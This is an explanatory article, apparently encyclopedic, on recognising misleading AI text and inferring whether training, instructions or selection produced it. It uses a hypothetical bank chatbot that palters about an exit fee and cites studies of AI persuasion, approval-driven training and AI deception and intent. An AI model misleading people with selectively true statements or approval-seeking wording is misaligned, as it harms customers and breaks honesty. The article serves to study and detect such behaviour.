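# Detecting persuasive but misleading AI outputs, and inferring the intent or optimisation behind them

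## What counts as a misleading AI output

A misleading AI output is text from an AI system that leaves a reasonable reader with a false belief, or with more confidence than the facts support, whether or not any sentence in it is false. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that generate text and are now used to answer customers' questions, summarise documents and argue for causes. Researchers have two tasks that are easily confused, which are to establish whether a text misleads and to establish why the system produced it. It may have done so by accident, because someone told it to, or because its training favoured text of that kind. The work draws on the philosophy of deception, consumer law, statistics, experiments with readers and measurements taken inside the models.

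### A savings account with an exit fee

In a hypothetical example, a customer with £10,000 asks a bank's chatbot about a one-year savings account and adds that she may need the money for a house in the spring. The account pays 4.5%, but withdrawing within the year incurs a fee equal to 180 days' interest. The chatbot replies: "You earn a fixed 4.5%, so £10,000 would grow by £450 over the year. You can open the account in minutes. You can withdraw whenever you like, although a charge linked to interest may apply in the first year."

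Every sentence in the reply is true, but a customer who relies on it will probably expect to lose a little interest if she withdraws early. If she withdraws after 90 days, she has earned about £111 but owes a fee of about £222, so she gets back about £9,889, less than she put in.

Regulators already treat this sort of writing as a fault. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *BCOBS 2 Communications and financial promotions* sets rules for how banks address customers. A firm may not stress a product's benefits without a fair and prominent indication of the risks, and may not "disguise, diminish or obscure" important information. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* covers omissions as well as statements, and the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers under the circumstances. Both tests depend on the communication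 and its likely audience.

The wording does not settle where the reply came from. At least four histories could end in exactly these sentences:

- The model made a mistake. In condensing a long page of terms, it kept the existence of the charge and lost its size.
- The bank's own marketing page was slanted, and the model summarised it faithfully.
- The bank instructed the chatbot to win new deposits.
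- Nobody gave any such instruction, but during training people had rated cheerful answers more highly, and the training had made cheerful answers more common.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) also lists rewards and instructions among the reasons a model's text can look deceptive. It adds that the model may have picked up habits of persuasive writing from its training text, which includes a great deal of advertising.

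### Three questions about one text

The savings reply raises three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Is the reader misled? To answer this, someone has to compare what readers believe after reading with the facts.
2. What process produced the text? The evidence is the source document, the instructions and the training history.
3. Did the system aim at the effect? This asks whether the soft wording appeared because it served a goal of the system's, so that a different goal would have brought different wording.

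Whether an output misleads is a separate question from whether anyone meant it to. A chatbot that faithfully summarises a bank's slanted brochure misleads the customer without aiming to. A chatbot instructed to sell may describe a fee as softly as it can and still mislead nobody, because the customer reads the terms. If the bank gave that instruction, it plainly wants deposits, but whether the chatbot aims at anything depends on what intent means for a machine, which is disputed. The hardest case to classify is a chatbot whose training rewarded it for winning approval. Nobody chose the outcome, but it differs from an accidental misreading because it will tend to recur wherever the terms contain bad news.

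Experiments give reason to assess a text's features separately from its effect on readers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro on questions of public policy, finance and health. In one condition, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal with specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without the techniques and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. A control group read static information cards. The number of manipulative cues in the model's messages did not consistently predict how far participants changed their beliefs and behaviour, so counting such cues is a poor substitute for finding out what readers came to believe.

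### Persuasion, manipulation, lies and paltering

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does through communication. If the chatbot shows the customer that the new account pays £100 a year more than her present one, and she moves her money, it has persuaded her with accurate information. Some writers use the word only for this honest kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues use a wider sense, in which manipulation is one form of persuasion. So do Jones and Bergen, partly because there may be no clear line between the two when a speaker selects facts to support a case. The wider sense suits the savings reply better, because the dispute there is over the chatbot's selection of facts.

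*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example through concealment or pressure. Saying "You have a family to think of. Do you want to be the one who waited?" pressures the customer without giving them any information about the account.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) splits the traditional definition of a *lie* into four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade turns out to be there. Under the traditional definition, the prisoner has still lied. The closest AI case is a chatbot that says "There is no exit fee" just after processing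 terms that include one. Calling that statement a lie assumes that the chatbot has beliefs and aims, because two of the four conditions concern the speaker's mind.

*Paltering* means misleading someone with true statements, through their selection, order or wording. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from a lie of omission, in which the deceiver passively lets a false belief stand. If the chatbot had left out the fee, that would have been an omission, but mentioning it so gently was closer to Mary's answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives another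 financial example of paltering, in which an assistant truthfully reports a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks.

Liang and colleagues define paltering by an intention to mislead, and Rogers and colleagues describe it as something a deceiver chooses to do. A reader who has only the text can see that true statements create a misleading impression, but has to infer the intention. Checking each claim for accuracy also fails to detect paltering, because the claims are true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, restricted to true claims, still misled people when promoting conspiracy theories.

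*Misleading output* is the broadest of these terms and does not require intent. A chatbot that confidently quotes last year's interest rate from an outdated page misleads the customer without lying or paltering. *Artificial Influence* (2023) likewise leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion, because systems can change people's beliefs inadvertently. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend to convince him of that.

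### How training and instructions shape the wording

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run hundreds of billions of words or more through the model and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, in the style of a textbook or a sales leaflet.

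Developers then train the model to give answers that people like. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human ratings. In the usual version it gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

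$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to check an answer against the facts. Raters comparing the breezy savings reply with one that opens with the £222 fee may well prefer the breezy one if they don't have the terms in front of them, and the reward model will then learn to score it higher. Liang and colleagues are among those who have measured how much this happens in practice.

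*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or selection has pushed outputs towards a target such as approval or sales. A bank can apply it without changing the model, by drafting fifty versions of the summary and keeping the one that brings in the most deposits.

Instructions can also shape a model's output. A *system prompt* is text that the operator, the company running the chatbot, places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The instruction "Encourage customers to open this account and keep the tone positive" might be enough to produce the savings reply. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in a minute without changing the model's numbers, so two banks could run the same model and give the same customer quite different accounts of the same fee. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the two chatbot conditions differed in the system prompt.

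### How well current systems persuade

Misleading outputs matter more because chatbots can be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in text conversations about UK policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

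The models' advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' message length and writing speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated very closely with its persuasive effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the number of accurate claims correlated less closely (0.75). The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). The researchers did not randomise accuracy, so these last figures are associations, but they give little reason to expect ordinary readers to catch a misleading chatbot unaided.

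The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes with a stranger, and Simon argues that outside the laboratory the hard part is getting people's attention. A bank's chatbot has less trouble with this than most, though, because its customers come to it with questions.

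### Counting a detector's errors

If readers can't be relied on to notice misleading replies, a bank or regulator might use an automated detector. In a hypothetical example, a detector checks 10,000 chatbot replies, 100 of which are misleading.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misleading | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

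A *false positive* is a harmless reply that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless replies it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. (In studies of human evaluators, "false positive rate" can instead mean the share of wrong answers that people accept.) A *false negative* is a misleading reply that the detector misses, and the *false negative rate* is the share of misleading replies it misses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. *Prevalence* is the share of all replies that are misleading, here 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged replies that are misleading, here 90 of 585, or about 15%.

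A detector that catches 90% of misleading replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones can still be wrong about most of what it flags. If 100 of a bank chatbot's 10,000 replies are misleading, the detector correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 495 harmless replies, a precision of about 15%. If 2,000 were misleading, the same error rates would give 1,800 correct flags and 400 false ones, a precision of about 82%. Precision measured on a test set that is half misleading text is therefore a poor guide to precision on the bank's own chatbot.

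Using the table also requires knowing which replies are misleading, which is difficult to establish. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label chatbot answers for paltering and related faults, agreement between labellers was close to chance (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The correct label also depends on what the detector is meant to find. A faithful summary of the bank's slanted brochure belongs in the top row if the detector is meant to find replies that mislead readers, and in the second row if it is meant to find chatbots instructed to sell.

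Most detectors give each reply a score, and users choose the threshold above which a reply is flagged. A lower threshold misses fewer misleading replies but flags more harmless ones. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen misleading reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two misleading replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The misleading reply scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how common misleading replies are, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still have low precision on a chatbot that rarely misleads.

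## What probability theory says about inferring selection from a text

The bank chatbot misled its customer with true statements. A true statement is weaker evidence when the writer chose it for its effect, and probability theory lets us calculate how much weaker. Reversing the same calculation gives the probability that someone chose the statements for their effect.

### Three favourable studies

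Suppose a reader wants to know whether a drug works and initially gives it a 50% chance. Each study of the drug is favourable with probability 0.6 if the drug works and 0.3 if it does not. A leaflet cites three studies, all genuine and favourable.

Suppose the writer had only these three studies, drawn at random from all the studies one could run, and would have cited them whatever they found. The chance of three favourable results is then 0.6³ = 0.216 if the drug works and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it does not. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is 8. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the starting odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1, and the reader's belief that the drug works rises from 50% to 89%.

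Now suppose the writer had ten studies and cites three favourable ones whenever the ten include that many. The reader should ask how often such a writer could produce this leaflet. With *p* as the chance that a single study is favourable,

$$P(\text{at least 3 favourable of 10}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

This probability is 0.988 if the drug works and 0.617 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, and the reader's belief that the drug works should rise only to about 62%, even though the leaflet's wording is identical. With five studies to choose from, it should rise to 81%. With twenty, it should reach only 51%, because the leaflet then provides almost no evidence.

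Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, makes the point with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had settled on those three flips beforehand, the probability is 89%, as with the first leaflet. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6%.

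In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky says that belief should rise with each point a one-sided speaker makes and drop sharply when the speaker stops, because stopping rules out further points. In the drug example, suppose the writer has ten studies and lists every favourable one. After the third, the reader knows only that at least three were favourable, and belief should be at 62%. If the list ends there, the reader learns that exactly three were favourable, and belief should fall to 14%.

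An earlier post in the same series, *The Bottom Line*, describes a "clever arguer" whom the owner of a box has hired to argue that it contains a diamond. The conclusion he writes at the bottom of the page is evidence only of which owner paid more. The material he assembles can still be evidence about the box's contents, because the facts limit what he can find. Similarly, the selecting writer fails to find three favourable studies 38% of the time if the drug is useless, but only about 1% of the time if it works. The small rise from 50% to 62% comes entirely from this difference.

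### Working backwards to the writer

A reader who has only the leaflet does not know which writer produced it. Suppose she starts at 50:50 on whether the drug works, and at 50:50 between the writer who cites three random studies and the one who selects three from ten. Averaged over whether the drug works, the first writer cites three favourable studies 12% of the time and the selecting writer does so 80% of the time. This likelihood ratio of 6.6 raises the probability that the selecting writer produced the leaflet to about 87%. Her probability that the drug works rises to 65%, which is between the two earlier answers and much nearer the lower one.

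Three favourable studies therefore say more about the writer than about the drug. But the 87% is fragile.

The probability that the writer selected the results depends on how common selecting writers are. If only 1% of leaflets come from them, the same likelihood ratio raises the probability to about 6%, which is the prevalence problem that detectors face. The probability also depends on what the reader knows about the drug. A reader who knows that the drug is useless should put it at 96%, since three favourable results by chance would be unlikely. A reader who knows that the drug works should put it at 82%, or at 58% if effective drugs gave favourable results 90% of the time, because an honest account of a very good drug looks much like a selective one.

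Inferring selection therefore requires a model of both an honest writer and a selecting one. We need to estimate how often the honest writer would produce this text, what the selecting writer had to choose from, and what rule they used to choose. In the drug example, we are given this information, but for a chatbot's reply, even listing the facts it might have mentioned is hard. An economist on the forum LessWrong suggested using a formal model of persuasion from economics to think about persuasive AI. In the resulting discussion, *Bayesian Persuasion*, one participant expects that defining the set of possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases.

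Suppose the leaflet instead cites two favourable studies and one unfavourable one. The random writer produces that mix 31% of the time. The selecting writer produces it only when exactly two of the ten studies are favourable, so that the third citation has to be unfavourable, which happens 12% of the time. Citing one unfavourable study therefore lowers the probability of the selecting writer from 87% to 28%.

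A shrewder writer would know this. *Strategic Argumentation*, an economic model of biased experts who may select but not lie, starts from the observation that such experts often volunteer points against themselves. One advertisement for the database program dBase IV disclosed that it cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. Suppose, then, that the selecting writer includes one unfavourable study on purpose whenever the ten studies allow it. The same mixed leaflet now points to selection with a probability of 75%. What it shows about the drug varies even more:

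| Who wrote the mixed leaflet | Chance of this leaflet if the drug works | Chance if it does not | Belief that the drug works |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has three random studies, cites all | 43% | 19% | 70% |
| Has ten, cites the three most favourable | 1% | 23% | 4% |
| Has ten, includes one unfavourable on purpose | 99% | 85% | 54% |

The 4% figure is so low, even though two of the three studies favour the drug, because if these three were the best that a determined advocate could find among ten, the other seven were all unfavourable. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* uses the same reasoning to question whether people are irrational when a weak argument makes them doubt its conclusion more, since they may be inferring that no stronger argument was available.

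Selection can also happen before there are any results. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) models a researcher who may choose which people enter a trial, or which of them receive the treatment, as well as which outcomes to publish. A reader who allows only for selective publication will trust a rigged trial if all its results are published.

### When a sceptical reader recovers the truth

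So far we have assumed that the writer follows a fixed rule, which the reader tries to guess. Economists also study writers who expect readers to be suspicious and adapt to it. Under some conditions, the reader's suspicion alone is enough to make the writer reveal the whole truth.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studies a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check each claim or because the law forbids lying. The buyer can also tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom shows that the salesman then discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

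A hypothetical version with savings accounts shows why. Suppose the exit fee is 0, 30, 90 or 180 days' interest, each equally likely, and customers know that every bank knows its own fee. If all the banks stay silent, customers expect the average, 75 days. The banks charging 0 and 30 days do better by publishing their fees. Customers then expect a silent bank to charge 90 or 180 days, an average of 135, so the bank charging 90 publishes too. Only the bank charging 180 days stays silent, so customers can infer its fee.

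Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always disclose everything, so whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. A buyer who reasons correctly about his strategy is also right on average, so any estimates that were too high would have to be offset by others that were too low. None are too low, so her estimate always equals the one she would reach under full disclosure.

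The result holds only if the buyer takes the salesman's report into account. In another equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone, she ignores whatever he reports and he therefore tells her nothing useful. Milgrom sets this equilibrium aside as unnatural, since a buyer would not ignore precise information. Yudkowsky similarly warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone irritated by an opposing argument usually knows the best arguments on their own side already, so hearing it gives them no reason to suppose that further, unseen evidence favours them. One-sided arguments deserve the most suspicion when the reader is new to the subject, as many people who ask a chatbot a question are.

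Milgrom's conclusion also depends on the buyer's unusual ability to verify, in effect, the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom shows that when she can take in only a few of the facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he showed her. The writer who reports three of ten studies is in the same position as this salesman. The sceptical reader's 62% is the right figure for what she has seen, and her scepticism protects her from overconfidence, but all ten studies would usually have told her much more.

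The buyer is worse off if she does not know how many facts the salesman has, a case that Milgrom mentions but does not explore. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. He reports good results and stays silent about bad ones, so the buyer cannot tell whether a silent seller had a bad result or an inconclusive one. If half of all products are good and 40% of tests are inconclusive, a buyer who meets silence should put the chance of a good product at 29%, even if the seller knows it is bad. In this model, sellers always withhold some information. A chatbot answer that mentions no fee raises the same difficulty, because the source document may not have mentioned one either.

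Competition between interested parties can help a reader learn what one of them has left out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a reader may not need competition if she is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and what the parties want. If she is not, competition is not generally enough, although it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a separate paper on competition, Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the mechanism by saying that the truth comes out if, whatever it is, somebody wants it known. For example, a bank that doesn't charge a £222 fee has a reason to mention that its rival does, but if all the banks charge the fee, none of them has a reason to mention it.

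Courts are based on the same idea, and Yudkowsky thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, an additional sender can leave the reader worse off, because each sender may disclose less when others are disclosing.

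*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can benefit even when he can't conceal anything. In its example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run, and the law makes him report its full outcome. With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone, and with a perfect investigation she would convict 30%. To maximise convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 30% + (3/7 × 70%) = 60% of defendants. Half of those are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts them all.

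The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and her beliefs are accurate. She puts guilt at 50% for the defendants she convicts, half of whom are guilty, and at 0% for those she acquits, none of whom are. Weighted by frequency, these beliefs average 30%, the probability she started with, as Bayes' rule requires. Yet she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would, without giving her a false belief. By the definition of misleading output used so far, he has not misled her, and a test that compares readers' beliefs with the facts would not detect what he did.

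All these models assume that readers think about what they are not shown. *What you see* examines the possibility that people never ask what is missing because selection doesn't come to mind. Such a reader would take the leaflet's 89% at face value.

### How much evidence selection leaves behind

In one simple case, there is an exact formula for measuring optimisation pressure. Suppose a bank's model writes *n* drafts of a reply independently, and the bank sends the one that scores highest on some measure, such as expected deposits. A reader who gets one reply wants to know whether it was chosen this way or is an ordinary draft.

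A draft's percentile *u* is the share of ordinary drafts that its score beats. An ordinary draft's percentile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. The highest-scoring of *n* drafts falls below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *uⁿ*, so its density is *nuⁿ⁻¹*. The likelihood ratio in favour of selection is therefore also *nuⁿ⁻¹*. With ten drafts, a reply at the 95th percentile is 6.3 times as likely to come from a bank that selects as from one that does not, and a reply at the 50th percentile is about 1/51 as likely.

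To get the average strength of the evidence, take the logarithm of this ratio and average it over the replies that a selecting bank sends. The result is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the selected outputs from the unselected ones:

$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The second term appears because log *u* averages −1/*n* for the winning draft. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Choosing the best of 10 drafts gives about 1.4 nats, a factor of 4 in the odds. The bank's choice from fifty versions of its summary gives 2.9 nats, a factor of about 19, and the best of 100 gives 3.6 nats, a factor of about 37. A reader who starts at 50:50 would end at roughly 80%, 95% and 97% respectively. These figures are averages on a logarithmic scale, and any single reply may give more or less.

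These calculations assume that the reader knows the score and how the model writes when nobody selects, since she needs both to calculate *u*. If she can tell only whether a reply is in the better half of ordinary drafts, the best of 10 gives her 0.69 nats on average instead of 1.4.

The unselected texts used for comparison must also be based on the same source material. If the bank's brochure is slanted, a faithful summary of it will look selected compared with summaries of a neutral brochure. A developer who has both versions of a model and the original instructions can make the right comparison, but a customer with only one reply can't.

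Evidence from independent replies adds up. Five replies, each the best of 10, give 7 nats on average, which is odds of over 1,000 to 1. If the reader doesn't know the score but has a list of 1,000 candidates that includes it, and initially treats them all as equally likely, not knowing which is right reduces her evidence by at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Five replies might therefore leave her with almost no evidence, but ten would still give at least 7 nats on average. Working out *which* score produced the replies is a further problem of recovering a goal from behaviour.

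Researchers already use large collections in this way to look for selection in published science. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* reviews methods that examine the distribution of p-values across many findings, or compare published results with systematic replications. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.)

Addition requires independence, though. A hundred customers who receive the same winning reply have one piece of evidence between them.

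### Selecting on a flawed score

Selection can mislead readers when the score used to choose a text depends on something besides accuracy, such as the approval of a rater who cannot check the facts. It can also be harmless, as when a bank drafts ten replies and sends the clearest.

Write the score as

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} + \text{persuasive error}$$

where persuasive error is whatever makes a reply look better than it is, such as a cheerful tone about a fee. Suppose the two parts vary independently from draft to draft, each follows a bell curve, and each averages zero. A draft that comes top has probably done well on both, so selection raises both. The gain divides between them in proportion to their variances (the squares of their typical spreads). The table gives the average winner, with accuracy measured in units of its own spread.

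| Drafts | Evidence of selection (nats) | Accuracy, equal spreads | Persuasive error, equal spreads | Accuracy, error spread twice as wide | Persuasive error, error spread twice as wide |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The winners are more accurate than ordinary drafts, but anyone who judges them by the score will overrate them by their persuasive error, which grows as *n* increases. This is a form of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, by which a measure becomes a poorer guide once people select on it.

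Milgrom analyses the same effect in auctions, where it is called the winner's curse. Several companies estimate the value of an oil tract, each with some error, and the highest bidder tends to be one that has overestimated it. Even if every estimate is unbiased before the auction, the winner's will be too high on average. A similar effect occurs in science because striking results are easier to publish. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, notes that published estimates of effect sizes are often too large by a factor of two or more.

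Accuracy rises in the table only because it varies independently of persuasive error. In the savings reply the two are negatively correlated, since stating the £222 fee makes the reply more accurate but less inviting. If persuasive error keeps its wider spread and the correlation is −0.75, the best of ten drafts gains 2.7 in persuasive error and loses about 0.5 in accuracy. With these spreads, accuracy falls when the correlation is below −0.5.

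Rare tricks can have a similar effect without any correlation. Suppose that persuasive error is zero in most drafts, but one draft in a hundred contains a line so appealing that the draft wins regardless of its accuracy. The chance that at least one draft contains such a line is about 10% with ten drafts and 63% with a hundred. Choosing from a hundred drafts instead of ten lowers the winner's average accuracy from about 1.4 to 1.1, because the appealing line then usually determines which draft wins. Training experiments are needed to establish how closely real approval scores resemble any of these cases.

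The column for evidence of selection would be the same in all of them, because it depends only on *n*. A bank that sends the most accurate of ten drafts leaves the same 1.4 nats of evidence as a bank that sends the one most likely to bring in deposits. A reader can therefore have overwhelming evidence that somebody selected a text and still not know whether to distrust it, because that depends on what the score rewarded.

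## Whether deception by an AI system requires intent

A reader may know that somebody selected a text for its effect and still be unsure whether to call it deception. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers define deception differently, and they disagree mostly about intent. The savings reply is a useful test case because the chatbot could have produced it in any of four ways. It may have lost a detail from the terms, summarised a slanted brochure, followed an instruction to win deposits, or learned in training that people reward cheerful answers.

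### The traditional definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success. If a bank hopes to mislead a customer about the size of a fee, but she reads the terms and learns the amount, the bank has not deceived her.

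Some dictionaries define deceiving as causing a false belief, which includes doing so by accident. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that Steffi has inadvertently deceived him. Many others reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and hold that she has only misled him. On this second view, the chatbot that lost the size of the fee misled the customer without deceiving her.

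People can deceive through a machine, so the traditional definition applies easily to the bank. A bank that told the chatbot to win deposits deceived customers if it wanted them to underestimate the fee, but not if it never thought about the fee. If the chatbot misled customers because training rewarded cheerful answers, perhaps nobody wanted them to underestimate the fee. Under the traditional definition, that is deception only if the chatbot has beliefs and intentions of its own. According to Jones and Bergen, some researchers think that language models have the right kind of connection to the world for beliefs or intentions, while others think that they learn only patterns in the form of language.

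One revised definition of deception doesn't require the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. In an example from the philosophical literature, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. Under the revised definition he has deceived her, because he intentionally caused her to believe something false that he didn't himself believe was true. This definition would suit a machine with no settled beliefs, but it still requires intention. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier research on language in apes, is stricter. It requires an agent to mislead others while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the facts, and it advises caution with words like "deception" where an experiment cannot establish both. Some researchers look for such representations inside the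 model.

### Intent as the reason for an action

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent without first settling what mental states a machine has. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

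The formal condition compares the agent's actual policy *π*, its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative policy *π̂*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\!\left[U_{Y_{\pi\mid W}}\right]$$

The left side is the agent's expected payoff from its actual policy. The right side is its expected payoff from the alternative if someone fixed the outcomes *Y*, in the circumstances *W*, at the values the actual policy would have produced. The agent intends those outcomes in those circumstances if the inequality holds and would fail for any smaller set of outcomes or circumstances. This last requirement excludes side effects.

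Suppose the savings chatbot scores one point for each account that a customer opens. Of every 100 customers, 30 open an account even when they know the fee, 30 open one only if they think the fee is small, and 40 never do. Vague wording that makes the fee seem small therefore wins 60 accounts, and plain wording wins 30. Now suppose that customers would believe the fee was small even after reading the plain version. Plain wording would also win 60 accounts, and the chatbot would gain nothing by being vague. So by this definition, the chatbot intends the false belief as a means of winning accounts. It intends the belief only for the 30 customers whose decision depends on it. The belief doesn't change what the other 70 do, so the requirement for the smallest set of circumstances excludes them.

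The answer can change if the chatbot is scored differently. Suppose it scores 1 for a short reply and 0.8 for a longer one that spells out the fee. Even if the user were guaranteed to form the false belief after the longer reply, that reply would still score 0.8, so the chatbot would still choose the short one. The false belief is therefore a side effect of brevity. For the chatbot trained on human approval, the answer depends on why raters liked the reply. The false belief is again a side effect if they liked the tone, but the definition counts it as intended if they liked the reply because it left them thinking that the account had no serious drawback.

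Ward and colleagues' account of intent covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that the agent foresees as almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it does not need the passengers to die, but he indirectly intends their deaths. A chatbot that pursued brevity and could foresee the customer's mistake would be in a similar position.

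Outsiders can't usually inspect a commercial chatbot's goals or its picture of the world, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test: guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana but carried on when the user mentioned an apple, so by their test it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

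Another of their examples shows a weakness in the test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him, because it refused once his knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Testing the savings chatbot would raise the same problem, because adding "the customer has already opened the account" removes the reason to sell but also changes what the customer needs to know. The published demonstrations are a few individual exchanges, so they show how the method works but not how reliable it is.

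According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the definition of AI deception in Ward et al. (2023) requires intent of this kind and so excludes accidental misleading. The 2026 paper assesses intent at the level of design, where an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This shifts attention to the developer. A developer who rewarded approval in the hope of getting helpful answers did not design the chatbot to mislead, even if the chatbot learned that vagueness about fees earns approval.

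### Signals that work by misinforming

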